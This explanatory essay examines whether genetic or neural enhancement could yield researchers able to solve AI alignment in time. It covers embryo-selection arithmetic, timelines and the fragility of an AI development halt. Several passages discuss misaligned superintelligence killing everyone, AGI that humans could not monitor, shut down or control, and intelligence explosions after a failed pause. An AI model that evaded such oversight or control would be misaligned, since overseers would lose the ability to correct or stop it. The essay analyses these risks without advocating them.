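# Whether moderately enhanced humans could solve AI alignment or hold their own against superintelligence

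## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

Human intelligence enhancement is the use of technology to raise people's general mental ability, for example by choosing among embryos, editing genes or connecting brain regions with implants. Some advocates prefer the term "human intelligence amplification" (HIA). A small group of writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence recommend it because they think the people now working on AI alignment will probably fail, and that more intelligent people might succeed.

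Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend, even when it is more capable than they are. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky describes the task more starkly as shaping a powerful artificial mind "such that it does not kill everyone". He is referring to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

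### What Yudkowsky and Soares propose

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They set out their fullest case for enhancement on its companion site, If Anyone Builds It, under the heading *Why would making humans smarter help?*

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that alignment is solvable in principle but that today's researchers are nowhere near solving it. Scientists in most fields can be patient because they learn by failing and trying again, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a misaligned superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from the failure. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they use the term "first critical try" for the first attempt that has to succeed because a mistake would be fatal.

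Many alignment researchers hope AI will help with problems they cannot solve themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would fail because an AI able to solve a deep problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and its users could not check whether its solution was safe. They think smarter humans would be a better choice. They call humans "pre-aligned" because even the most intelligent share the basic motives of everyone else and reason in ways that others can usually follow. They also think that very able researchers might know when their own ideas were wrong, and that current researchers do not.

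*If Anyone Builds It* calls the plan very uncertain, but also the most promising of several non-AI routes that deserve investment. The plan depends on a large number of enhanced researchers, years or decades for them to work, and a halt, meaning an enforced stop to the development of more capable AI.

### Where the proposal came from

The idea of enhancing people before attempting alignment is older than the book. One commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* recalls arguing for that order in 2011. According to the commenter, MIRI disagreed because it expected to solve both AI capabilities and alignment quickly by itself.

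Yudkowsky recommended enhancement to a wide audience in the spring of 2023. In March he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *TIME* magazine. He guessed that making superhuman intelligence safe could reasonably take at least half as long as the sixty-odd years that AI research had needed to reach its current abilities. Dwarkesh Patel then asked him what anyone would do with the extra time, in a podcast interview that Metacast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) dates to 6 April. Yudkowsky answered that a sane planet would shut AI development down and work on making people smarter. He called this one "Hail Mary" pass among several and doubted that there would be time for genetically engineered children. His other suggestions included using brain scanners to train people to notice their own rationalising, and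 simulating whole brains in software. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, cites a tweet by Yudkowsky from the same month for the hope that very smart people would solve alignment.

Yudkowsky later became more pessimistic about what unenhanced people could do. Commenters under the MIRI update quote him as no longer believing that civilisation as it stands could solve alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work without intelligence augmentation first. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, an online dialogue, quotes a bleaker guess, in which he wrote that a community of "non-upgraded" researchers given a hundred years "picks out a plausible-sounding non-solution and kills everyone". These remarks make the proposal a claim about ability. If a century of ordinary work would end in a wrong answer, a halt alone would only postpone the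 failure.

In January 2024, MIRI (2024) reported that Yudkowsky and Soares thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and that smarter people should do it later. Other staff were more hopeful about present-day research. The update's example of enhancement was uploading, or copying a brain into software. By the time of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on biotechnology. This change affects how large an enhancement to expect, because engineers could speed up an uploaded mind or give it more hardware, while the skull limits the size of a biological brain.

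### IQ, standard deviations and rarity

An IQ score shows how a person did on a set of mental tests compared with other people of the same age. Test makers set the population average at 100 and adjust the scores to follow the bell-shaped normal curve, usually with a standard deviation (SD) of 15 points. The SD measures how spread out the scores are. About two thirds of people score within one SD of the average, between 85 and 115, and scores become much rarer with each further SD.

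| Level | IQ | Share of people at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | 1 in 2 |
| +1 SD | 115 | 1 in 6 |
| +2 SD | 130 | 1 in 44 |
| +3 SD | 145 | 1 in 740 |
| +4 SD | 160 | 1 in 32,000 |
| +5 SD | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| +6 SD | 190 | 1 in 1 billion |
| +7 SD | 205 | 1 in 780 billion |

IQ scores are imperfect estimates of general intelligence, the common factor behind correlations between different mental tests. People who do well on one kind of test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as completing visual patterns.

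The lower rows of the table need some caution. A test maker would have to examine many millions of people to learn what a one-in-3.5-million performance looks like, but the samples that set the scale usually run to thousands, so the figures far above +4 come from the shape of the curve rather than direct measurement. The scale also ranks people without showing how much ability separates them, so nobody knows whether the step from +6 to +7 adds as much problem-solving power as the step from +1 to +2.

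Alignment research also draws on qualities that the tests barely measure. Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, lists creativity, wisdom, taste and judgement among the traits he wants to increase. He still accepts IQ as a "very imperfect but measurable and sufficient proxy" for problem-solving ability. That seems reasonable for comparing methods, but IQ is a weaker basis for predicting what a person at +7 could do, since there is probably no such person to observe.

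### Gain and level

A gain is how much a person's ability rises, in standard deviations (SDs). A level is where the person stands relative to the population average. Most confusion about the proposal comes from mixing up gains and levels.

A gain of 1 SD moves an average person to an IQ of 115, a level that about one person in six already reaches. A gain of 2 SD moves the same person to 130, which about one person in 44 already reaches. The same 2 SD gain would move someone who starts at +4 SD to +6 SD, a level that about eight people now alive would reach if the normal curve holds that far out. For methods that act before birth, the starting point is the ability the child would otherwise have had. Nobody can observe that directly, so estimating the child's final level from the gain requires knowing something about the parents.

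Yudkowsky and Soares call the improvement they want "modest", which they explain on the If Anyone Builds It website as "one or two steps beyond Einstein". This describes a final level of ability, above that of nearly everyone who has ever lived, so the gain required depends on where a person starts. They do not define a step, and no valid IQ score for Einstein exists. If we assume, for illustration, that Einstein was 5 standard deviations (SD) above the mean and that a step is 1 SD, their researchers would be at +6 or +7 SD. An average person would need a gain of 6 or 7 SD to reach that level, and a person already at +4 SD would need 2 or 3.

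The proposal calls enhancement "modest" in contrast to a human mind that grows into a superintelligence millions of times larger. The word is misleading if read as 15 or 30 extra IQ points for ordinary people. Moderate enhancement, meaning a gain of one to three SDs by any method, fits the proposal's description only if it goes to people who start near the top. Claims about enhancement that give a number of SDs but no starting point usually reflect this confusion.

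### Benson-Tilsen's target of +7

Benson-Tilsen calls an enhancement method weak if it adds less than 1 SD, medium if it adds 1 to 2.5, and strong if it adds more than 2.5, though he says the cutoffs are arbitrary. Moderate enhancement covers his whole medium band and the bottom of the strong one.

His goal is to have many people at +7. He reasons that getting safely through the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI, his usual term for the dangerous kind of AI) will probably require answers to philosophical problems that the current population cannot solve in the few decades available. A level of +6 occurs about once in a billion people, and +7 about once in a trillion by his rounding, so a world of eight billion contains a few people at +6 and most likely nobody at +7. If the existing population cannot solve the problem, the people who solve it must be above the current maximum.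 He stops at +7 because changing the process that creates humans carries many risks, and he considers going further an unnecessary one.

The argument derives its target from who exists today and hardly considers the problem itself. It works if the lack of progress comes from a ceiling on individual ability. A shortage of researchers, or institutions that reward the wrong work, would also explain the lack of progress, and then +7 might be more than anyone needs. The argument also doesn't show that +7 would be enough. The figure is still useful as a statement of its author's aim, because it allows a direct check on moderate gains. A gain of 3 SD reaches +7 from a start of +4, a level found in one person in 32,000. A gain of 2 SD requires a start of +5, and a gain of 1 SD requires a start of +6.

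### Solving the problem and coping with the result

Enhanced people could be "enough" in either of two senses. They would pass the *solving test* if they could work out how to build an aligned superintelligence before any superintelligence exists. They would pass the *coping test* if they could manage a superintelligence that already exists and may not be aligned. Coping includes oversight, in which people judge, correct or approve what an AI system does or produces, and open contest, in which the system works against them.

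A gain of 2 SD could decide the solving test and make almost no difference to the coping test. In the solving test, the problem stays equally hard while people become more able and take their time, so if some level of ability is enough, they only have to reach it. In the coping test, they have to keep up with an AI that may be far ahead from the start and may keep improving.

Critics often judge the proposal by whether enhanced humans could hold their own against a superintelligence, although its aim is for them to solve alignment. A comment on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* objects that a person with an IQ of 200 would have no clear way to control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. An IQ of 2,000 is meaningless, since IQ only ranks people against other people and the score would be about 127 SD above the average. If the number only stands for a very wide gap, the objection may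 well be right. But it does not apply to Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal, in which enhanced researchers are supposed to finish their work before such an AI is running.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that enhanced humans might be able to solve alignment. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they write that researchers "well past the Einstein level" probably could not solve alignment and build a safe superintelligence under the time pressure of an arms race. Their proposal does not require enhanced researchers to match a superintelligence, only to be able to design an aligned one deliberately. Today's companies instead train systems that they do not understand.

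Benson-Tilsen also hopes enhancement will help before AGI arrives. He argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that unusually intelligent AI developers would see more easily that what they were building could not be monitored, shut down or controlled. In effect, he denies that anyone would pass the coping test. In *New cause area*, a restatement from March 2026, he puts a pause first and adds that humanity would "still need an out", a role he gives to enhancement.

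These writers also expect enhanced people to help in ways that neither test measures. Yudkowsky and Soares think smarter people would be better at designing treaties, professional rules and institutions, and that faster progress in science and medicine would weaken the case for rushing to superhuman AI. Benson-Tilsen argues at length that if millions of geniuses were already working on cancer and ageing, fewer people would see a reason to risk building superhuman AI. One speaker in *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* cares more about enhanced people working on AI policy than on technical alignment. All of this could help prevent or delay a dangerous system, and it might need much smaller gains than solving alignment.

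The coping test matters, even though none of these proponents claims that enhancement would pass it, because a halt might fail or end early. Even if researchers did find a solution, someone would still have to switch on a system more capable than its makers and decide whether to trust what it did. AI developers already face a milder version of that difficulty. Present alignment methods depend on human supervision, and *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that people will not be able to supervise superhuman models reliably.

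## How large a gain could be produced, and when

Nobody has yet shown that a technology can produce a lasting gain of even 1 SD in the general intelligence of a healthy, well-nourished person. Parents can already buy a much smaller expected gain by choosing among embryos. Gains of 2 or 3 SD exist only as projections. The most developed of these involve changes before birth, and children take about twenty years to grow into researchers, so a useful method must produce a large enough gain and be available early enough.

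| Method | Evidence in people | Projected gain | Earliest use in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, training, brain stimulation | Temporary or narrow improvements | Small | Now |
| Choosing one of ten embryos | On sale, with no adult results yet | 3 to 6 IQ points | About 2050 |
| Repeated selection or many edits before birth | None | Perhaps 3 SD | 2050s to 2070s |
| Gene editing in adult brains | None for intelligence | 2 to 3 SD at best | Probably decades away |
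| Brain interfaces | Implants with fewer than 10,000 connections | Unknown | Probably decades away |

### Drugs, training and brain stimulation

These methods would be the fastest, because they work on adults who already have careers. Caffeine and other stimulants keep tired people alert, and people who practise a reasoning task get better at that task. Neither effect is a rise in general intelligence, which would have to last and improve performance on unfamiliar problems.

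In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen dismisses drugs, brain training and better sleep as "weaksauce". He is a little less sure about magnetic stimulation of the brain, which he thinks might remove something that holds a person back, such as an inhibition, but would probably not raise the limit of what that person can work out at their best. These are his judgements, not a summary of trials.

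He also gives a general reason to expect little from simple interventions, which he calls Algernon's law. If a small change to the brain raised intelligence without a drawback, it would probably have evolved already. A change that has not evolved is therefore likely to have a drawback, or to be one that evolution could not produce. The law has exceptions because modern people live in different conditions from their ancestors. For example, a brain that used more energy would have put our ancestors at risk of starvation, but people today could eat a bit more.

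Removing a known harm is much easier. A commenter on *New cause area* claims that programmes against lead exposure raise IQ for less than a dollar per point. Benson-Tilsen supports such programmes but points out that the gain can't be repeated once the lead is gone. The programmes bring people up to the level they would have reached without lead exposure, and a researcher who starts at +4 SD has probably not lost much to lead.

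### What embryo selection can deliver

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the best score. Mother Jones (2026) reports that Nucleus, an American start-up, screens embryos for IQ and hundreds of health conditions for a few thousand dollars on top of the cost of IVF. Another company, Herasight, gives clients IQ predictions.

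The expected gain is the selection intensity multiplied by the standard deviation (SD) of the score among siblings, measured in IQ points. The selection intensity is how many SDs above the mean the best of several random draws from a normal curve lies, on average. For ten draws it is about 1.54.

To find the spread, start with a score that explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, which is roughly what Benson-Tilsen credits to an existing public score. Variance is the square of the SD, so across the whole population the predictions have an SD of √0.12 × 15, or about 5.2 points. Siblings differ less than strangers do, because they draw their genes from the same two parents. In the standard model, only half of the genetic variance lies between siblings, so we divide 5.2 by √2 and get about 3.67 points. In one line:

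gain = selection intensity × 15 × √(share of variance explained ÷ 2)

For ten embryos this gives 1.54 × 3.67, or about 5.65 IQ points (0.38 SD). The next table gives the results for other numbers of embryos and other scores.

| Embryos to choose from | Score explains 4% | Score explains 12% | Score explains 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 2.1 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
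| 10 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 11.9 | 24.3 |

Published estimates differ mainly because they are based on scores of different accuracy. Mother Jones cites a 2019 article in the journal *Cell*, by Karavani and colleagues, that put the average gain from screening five embryos at 2.5 points. The formula gives that result for a score that explains about 4 per cent of the variance. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's more optimistic 2014 estimates belong near the right-hand column, because Shulman and Bostrom anticipated much better scores than anyone had at the time.

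Better scores would increase the gain from ordinary embryo selection, but not enough to produce moderate enhancement. Even with a score that explained half the variance, choosing the best of ten embryos would yield less than 1 SD. With a score that explained 12 per cent, parents would need to choose from roughly 25,000 embryos to gain 1 SD. Even ten is generous, because egg retrieval works poorly for many women over 35, and an embryo with a high score may fail to implant.

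The real gain is also smaller than the table shows, because scores are less accurate within families. Geneticists build a score by comparing people from many different homes. Parents who pass on favourable variants may also provide more books or better schools, so the score partly reflects the effect of the home. Embryos of the same couple would grow up in the same home, so this part of the score doesn't help in choosing between them. The best of ten embryos would gain about 4.2 points if three quarters of the predicted effect remained when comparing siblings, and 2.8 if half remained.

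A single family also couldn't count on the average gain. Even with the full 5.65 points, about three in ten children chosen from ten embryos would score below what their parents could have expected from an embryo picked at random. This assumes that siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, which is typical.

### Company claims and the wrong comparison

Scientists outside the companies are unimpressed. Sophie von Stumm, a psychologist at the University of York, told Mother Jones that embryo selection offers "a very minimal gain" and that choosing embryos to get clever children is currently "pretty impossible". A spokeswoman for Nucleus replied that the science had "advanced significantly", particularly for IQ. They could both be right, because moving from a score that explains 4 per cent of the variance in IQ to one that explains 12 per cent raises the predicted gain from choosing among five embryos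 by about 70 per cent, but only to 4.3 IQ points. Herasight's communications director called it "borderline nonsense" to look at an embryo's predicted IQ on its own, though he added that clients might consider it after checking for serious health risks.

The evidence for the scores is a little better than the evidence for the product. In comments under *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen (2026) says that researchers have tested the scores for IQ on siblings and that hundreds of the variants hold up. He also cites a paper in which Herasight argues that the genetic effects on cognitive ability are direct and reliable. Herasight profits from that conclusion, and Benson-Tilsen is trying to set up an independent body to check such claims.

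He criticises the common sales practice of quoting the difference between the highest and lowest embryo, when the useful figure is the difference between the highest and the average. On a normal curve, the lowest of ten embryos should fall as far below the average as the highest rises above it, so quoting the full range doubles the apparent gain from 5.65 points to 11.3.

People make a similar mistake when they compare the chosen child with the general population. Suppose a couple's children would average 115 without selection, and the best of ten embryos might average about 120. Selection adds five or six points, since the children would have been 15 points above average anyway. An advertisement that describes such children as 20 points above average may be accurate and still overstate the effect of selection almost fourfold.

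Readers can also mistake a projected gain for a demonstrated one. Every figure in the table is a prediction based on data from people who were not selected as embryos. Benson-Tilsen says that companies have offered polygenic screening of embryos for only about five years, so even the earliest children are far too young to show whether it raised their adult intelligence. To judge a quoted gain from embryo selection, it helps to know what the comparison group was and whether anyone has tested the children.

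### Repeated selection and many edits

A single choice among siblings has sharply diminishing returns. Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only doubles the gain. Repeated selection would avoid this. Technicians would grow eggs and sperm from stem cells, combine them, pick the best embryo, turn its cells into new eggs and sperm, and begin again without anyone being born between rounds. Each round reshuffles the genes, so the gains add up. One choice among ten embryos raises the polygenic score by about 1.1 of its own SDs. Nine or ten rounds could raise it by about 10 SD if useful variation did not shrink along the way, although in practice it would shrink somewhat.

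Benson-Tilsen prefers a version he calls iterated meiotic selection. Meiosis is the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and he proposes inducing it repeatedly in cultured cells and selecting among the results. In his *Overview*, he estimates that the method could shift a polygenic score by more than 10 SD for very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work, if biologists learn to do it. To convert this shift into IQ, he uses a score that explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ. Such a score correlates with IQ at about 0.35, which he rounds down to a third, so shifting it by 10 SD would raise IQ by about 3.3 SD, or 50 points.

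This is the main argument that gains at the top of the moderate range are possible, but it relies on a long extrapolation. If the effect within families were only three quarters as large, the 3.3 SD gain would fall to 2.5. More seriously, no living person has a polygenic score near 10 SD above average, so the calculation assumes that thousands of small effects keep adding up in combinations nobody has observed. A commenter under the *FAQ* calls that assumption a grave error and warns that side effects could take decades to measure.

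Benson-Tilsen tells another commenter that IQ near the average can almost certainly be shifted by up to 0.8 SD, and that the data show no visible bend in the relationship up to about 2 SD on the trait. This evidence supports taking a child from average to +2 SD much better than from +4 to +6, and Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal needs people at the higher level. Benson-Tilsen says he aims to let parents have children with an average expected IQ of 175, or +5 SD. He is still investigating whether that is feasible, and considers it "pretty dubious" that anyone could safely reach 220.

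Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who wrote a long critique of the plan in late 2025, describes another difficulty with extreme selection. Selecting harder on a polygenic score also selects more for the score's errors, so the children's actual traits fall further short of the prediction. Larger genetic studies would reduce the problem, but they can never include many people from the far end of a trait's distribution because so few exist.

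With gene editing, technicians could write the same variants into a cell directly instead of waiting for a lucky combination. But intelligence depends on a great many variants, and current tools sometimes damage DNA. If each edit had a 99 per cent chance of causing no errors, a cell with 300 edits would have only about a 5 per cent chance of avoiding them all. Millidge therefore expects any sensible programme to combine editing with selection, so that technicians could discard the damaged cells.

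Both approaches face the same biological obstacle. Cells carry chemical marks that control which genes are active, and an egg, sperm or early embryo needs a particular pattern of these marks to develop normally. Benson-Tilsen thinks the main bottleneck is getting this pattern right in laboratory-grown cells. Pet cloning illustrates the risk. By his account, early cloners had to make hundreds of embryos to get one or a few healthy animals, and many of the others were miscarried or died soon after birth.

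### Changing adult brains

A method that worked on adults would avoid the twenty-year wait for subjects to grow up, and the subjects could consent for themselves. A commenter under the *FAQ* recalls Yudkowsky favouring adult gene therapy for this reason, using volunteers willing to risk their lives.

One proposed method is to edit variants associated with higher IQ into the brain cells of a living person. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* gives this an "optimistic ceiling" of +2 or +3 SD. The ceiling is lower than for germline methods (those that alter the egg, sperm or early embryo) because many of the relevant genes act during childhood. By adulthood, some of them are inactive and the brain has pruned many of its connections. The edits would also reach only some of the cells. He does not derive the figure from an experiment, and it describes the best result he can imagine rather than one to expect.

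Doctors have edited genes in living patients. Mother Jones describes KJ Muldoon, a baby born unable to clear ammonia from his blood. In early 2025, doctors in Philadelphia gave him a custom treatment that altered two DNA base pairs in his liver cells. Researchers had studied the faulty gene since the 1970s. An intelligence treatment would have to make many more changes, based on much weaker knowledge, in the brain, which is protected by the skull and the blood-brain barrier.

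Brain interfaces are even further from producing a large gain. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* says current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would need more than a million. Existing electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from. If a brain is connected to a computer, programmers don't know what the computer should do to help the person think. He sees more promise in linking distant regions of one brain, or two people's brains, because neurons might learn to use the new connections by themselves. Linking two brains might need a hundred times fewer connections, so it would be feasible sooner, but he is unsure that it would help much with hard philosophical problems.

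He lists two more speculative possibilities. Surgeons might transplant more than 100 million lab-grown neurons into a brain, or doctors might use signalling molecules to restore a childlike ability to learn. Nobody has a reliable estimate of what either would achieve.

Adult methods may not be faster in the end. In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen argues that billions of living people already provide data on which genes are linked to intelligence, while no comparable data exist for adult treatments. Testing one on a volunteer might take a year and yield a single result. Practice effects could spoil the tests, and animals cannot stand in for people because no good measure of animal intelligence carries over to humans. He expects the work to take decades unless somebody funds it on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and says he would probably leave his own field to join such a project.

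### Embryo editing, lab-made eggs and the law in 2026

The strong germline methods depend on technologies that are not ready. Millidge reported in late 2025 that biologists had made eggs and sperm from other cells in mice but not yet in humans. He also knew of no animal that had developed in an artificial womb from fertilisation to birth. Artificial wombs matter mainly for his scenario of millions of enhanced children. A smaller programme could rely on ordinary pregnancies.

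The only well-known attempt to edit embryos for reproduction was meant to make children immune to HIV, not to raise their intelligence. In 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls after he had deleted part of a gene. Nobody has independently confirmed that the edit worked. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. According to Mother Jones, he has since returned to research on embryo editing and says he aims to cure disease.

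Several start-ups now work in the same area. Preventive launched in 2025 with $30 million from investors including Brian Armstrong, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Preventive and a rival, Manhattan Genomics, say they want to prevent disease, not make children more intelligent. Some outside experts doubt that they will stop at preventing disease. Bootstrap Bio, which spoke openly about raising intelligence, closed for lack of money.

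Armstrong has described a future clinic that makes thousands of eggs from a client's blood or skin, screens the resulting embryos and edits the preferred one. Selecting among a thousand embryos would add about 12 IQ points if the polygenic score used explained 12 per cent of the variance in intelligence, so most of any gain beyond that would have to come from editing.

The law is a serious obstacle to embryo editing. Mother Jones lists Australia, the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and China among the places that prohibit it for reproduction. The US Congress also bars federal funding for research on such editing, which leaves private investors in control of that research. China issued rules in 2025 that may permit some manipulation of reproductive cells under government oversight. He Jiankui predicts that both China and the United States will soon legalise editing for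 reproduction, though he has a stake in that outcome.

Bans on editing might not cover repeated selection, since it changes which genes a child inherits without rewriting any of them. Benson-Tilsen makes this point in the *FAQ* but says he does not know whether governments would extend their bans. He expects legal barriers to fall once the techniques prove safe, because the same equipment would prevent disease. In *New cause area*, he estimates that about 45 per cent of the public supports using the technology against disease and 30 per cent supports using it to increase intelligence. Given those figures, increasing intelligence would probably be the last use to be approved.

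### When enhanced researchers could start work

A germline programme has to develop its methods, wait for children to grow up and give them time to do research. Benson-Tilsen allows at least 15 to 20 years for growing up. A commenter on his *New cause area* allows 20 to 25 years before an enhanced person becomes an active researcher, which seems more realistic because the field requires advanced training.

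If generous funding could make a strong method ready in five to ten years, the first children would be born between 2031 and 2036 and would begin serious research between 2051 and 2061. The five-to-ten-year assumption is favourable, since nobody has yet made a human egg from a stem cell.

Millidge is less optimistic and expects it to take 15 to 30 years before anyone can deploy the technology widely, because biological research is slow and regulators control every clinical step. He adds at least 20 years for the children to grow up and some more for them to solve the problems people want solved. His total is at least 40 to 50 years, which means 2065 to 2075. The two timetables differ partly because he wants a mass programme and partly because he doubts the biology will go quickly.

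Embryo selection can be done with existing technology, and a child selected in 2027 could be doing research by about 2050. But selection would raise that child's IQ by only a few points. A large gain would come later, if it can be achieved at all.

### Whether AI development leaves enough time

These dates look very late compared with most expectations about AI. Millidge says people in AI now consider a ten-year timeline, ending in 2035, to be long. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has written a scenario in which governments have to stop software progress in about 2030 to prevent an intelligence explosion, a rapid process in which AI systems build better AI systems. One commenter on the *FAQ* expects that by 2031 AI models will probably be able to learn to build their successors without human help, but thinks the process could stay slow for many years.

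Benson-Tilsen expects more time. Mother Jones reports that he puts the odds of AGI turning against humanity at around 20 per cent by 2050. He accepts that strong germline methods would be "almost totally useless" if AGI came within 15 years, but he thinks nobody can justify being more than 80 per cent sure that it will.

His *FAQ* gives two reasons. The first is that today's systems owe most of their ability to enormous amounts of human writing and examples. He argues that they copy the results of human thinking and still need far more data than people do to learn something new. The second is that, although AI now speeds up coding, he does not believe coding is what limits the most important research.

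A commenter objects that Benson-Tilsen's case dates from 2023 and 2025. Since 2023, developers have trained models to reason through long problems and act independently, and some of these models have proved new theorems and found unknown security flaws. Benson-Tilsen answers that he never expressed much doubt about theorem proving or hacking. That may be so, but his position is hard to test because he does not say which achievement would convince him that the important ideas are already in place.

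Benson-Tilsen's stronger argument works even if AGI is likely to come soon. Suppose AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year if it has not already arrived. It then has about a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 14 years, but it could take much longer. A programme that gave humanity a way out of the danger in 40 years instead of 50 would help if AGI arrived between those dates. The probability of that is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the probability is about 1 per cent, and he considers reducing extinction risk by even one percentage point well worth the effort.

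The calculation is correct, but it assumes that enhanced researchers would certainly solve alignment. If they had an even chance, both figures would halve. The same method can also estimate how likely enhanced people would be to arrive too late if AI development continued without a halt. The next table gives the chance that AGI has not arrived by each of three dates, counting from 2026. A 1 per cent yearly chance of AGI arriving comes close to Benson-Tilsen's reported 20 per cent chance by 2050.

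| Yearly chance of AGI | Not arrived by 2051 | Not arrived by 2061 | Not arrived by 2076 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 70% | 61% |
| 5% | 28% | 17% | 8% |
| 10% | 7% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

Enhancement is a reasonable main strategy for people in the first row, but for those in the other two it is unlikely to work unless something delays AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down the companies at the frontier of AI first and argue about enhancement afterwards, so their plan does not rely on AI arriving late. They write on If Anyone Builds It that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development", and that it offers no protection if a breakthrough comes in 2028 or 2032. They allow that narrow AI tools for biotechnology might speed up the work on enhancement.

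### How long a halt would have to last

On the favourable timetable, enhanced researchers would start work between 2051 and 2061. If they then needed ten years to solve alignment, a halt that began in 2028 would have to last 33 to 43 years. On Millidge's dates, it would have to last at least 37 to 47 years.

Some kinds of halt become more dangerous as they continue. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, examines the AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A. Under this plan, the United States and China would agree to pause software progress from about 2030 but keep building computing capacity, which researchers could use to make AI safer. Forethought points out that the same computers would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the agreement failed.

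Under Plan A, total computing capacity grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the pause collapsed in 2033, after two tenfold increases, the explosion would be about 25 times faster than without the pause. If it collapsed in 2040, after four, the explosion would be about 600 times faster. A process that would have lasted a year might take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second. Unused software ideas would also accumulate, and more companies and countries would acquire enough computers to try to start an explosion.

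This gives each side a reason to cheat. A country that secretly broke the agreement might have superintelligence within a week, and its rivals would know this was possible. Plan A tries to deter cheating by placing each country's data centres where the other can destroy them. Forethought doubts that a government would detect a violation in time, and doubts even more that it would carry out the threat. A government that destroyed the cheat's computers would lose its own, along with the factories and robots that much of the economy would depend on by then. Presidents also change, and a later one might not share the fears that led to the agreement.

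The problem is less serious for the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want. They would shut down the companies, and a ban could also cover the production of advanced chips, to keep computing capacity from building up. Forethought itself leans towards freezing hardware first and letting software advance slowly, because hardware can always be added later and is very hard to give up. It also warns that software advances are more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects. So even a stricter halt would need constant enforcement for decades, and researchers might meanwhile find ways to build dangerous AI with fewer computers.

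Millidge also expects the decades of biological research to improve our understanding of the brain, which people could then use to build AGI directly or to copy a human mind into software. He concludes that enhanced humans would arrive before AGI only in a "surprisingly narrow range of scenarios".

Benson-Tilsen draws the opposite lesson from the fragility of a halt. If humanity has only one long-term solution, he argues in the *FAQ*, reaching it a year sooner is worth as much as making the halt last a year longer. As a rough illustration, a halt with a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year would survive 40 years about 30 per cent of the time. Shortening the wait to 30 years would raise that to 40 per cent. Lowering the yearly chance of collapse to 1 per cent would raise it to 67 per cent, even if the wait were still 40 years.

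## How many more people a gain would put at the top

An enhancement method that is ready in time must also produce enough very able people to matter. That number depends on how large the gain is, how many people receive it and how able they are to begin with.

### Why a small gain matters most at the top

The normal curve thins out faster the further it gets from the average. *The power of selection* (Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, 2022) puts a one-in-a-thousand level at about 3.1 SD above the average and a one-in-a-million level at about 4.7 SD, so people at the higher level are a thousand times rarer although the two levels are 1.6 SD apart. If everyone gained 0.5 SD, the number of people above +2 SD would roughly triple, the number above +4 SD would rise sevenfold, and the number above +6 SD would rise nineteenfold.

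To calculate the effect of a particular programme, let Q(c) be the share of people who are more than c SDs above the average:

Q(c) = ∫ (1/√2π) e^(−x²/2) dx, from c to infinity

This integral has no simple solution, but any spreadsheet can compute it. Someone who gains g SDs will pass the cutoff c if they started above c − g. If a randomly chosen fraction f of the population receives the gain, then:

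new share above c = (1 − f) × Q(c) + f × Q(c − g)

Benson-Tilsen works through two cases for an IQ of 160, or +4 SD. In the first, 10 per cent of people gain 0.5 SD. About one person in 31,600 is at +4 SD or above and about one in 4,300 is at +3.5 SD or above, so IQs of 160 or above become 7.3 times as common among the recipients. Across the whole population, they become about 1.6 times as common (0.9 + 0.1 × 7.3).

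In the other case, only 1 per cent of people gain 3 SD. To reach an IQ of 160, they need to start at least 1 SD above the mean, as about one person in six does, so IQs of 160 or more become about 5,000 times as common among them. The multiple for the whole population is 0.99 + (0.01 × 5,000), or about 50. The next table adds gains of 1 and 2 SD.

| Gain | Multiple among recipients | If 1% receive it | If 10% receive it |
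|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 7.3 | 1.06 | 1.6 |
| 1 SD | 43 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| 2 SD | 718 | 8.2 | 73 |
| 3 SD | 5,009 | 51 | 502 |

Benson-Tilsen estimates very roughly that a weak method needs at least a hundred times as many users as a strong one to have the same effect on the top of the distribution. The table supports this estimate. To add the same number of people with IQs of 160 or more, a gain of 1 SD needs about 120 times as many recipients as a gain of 3 SD, and a gain of 0.5 SD needs nearly 800 times as many.

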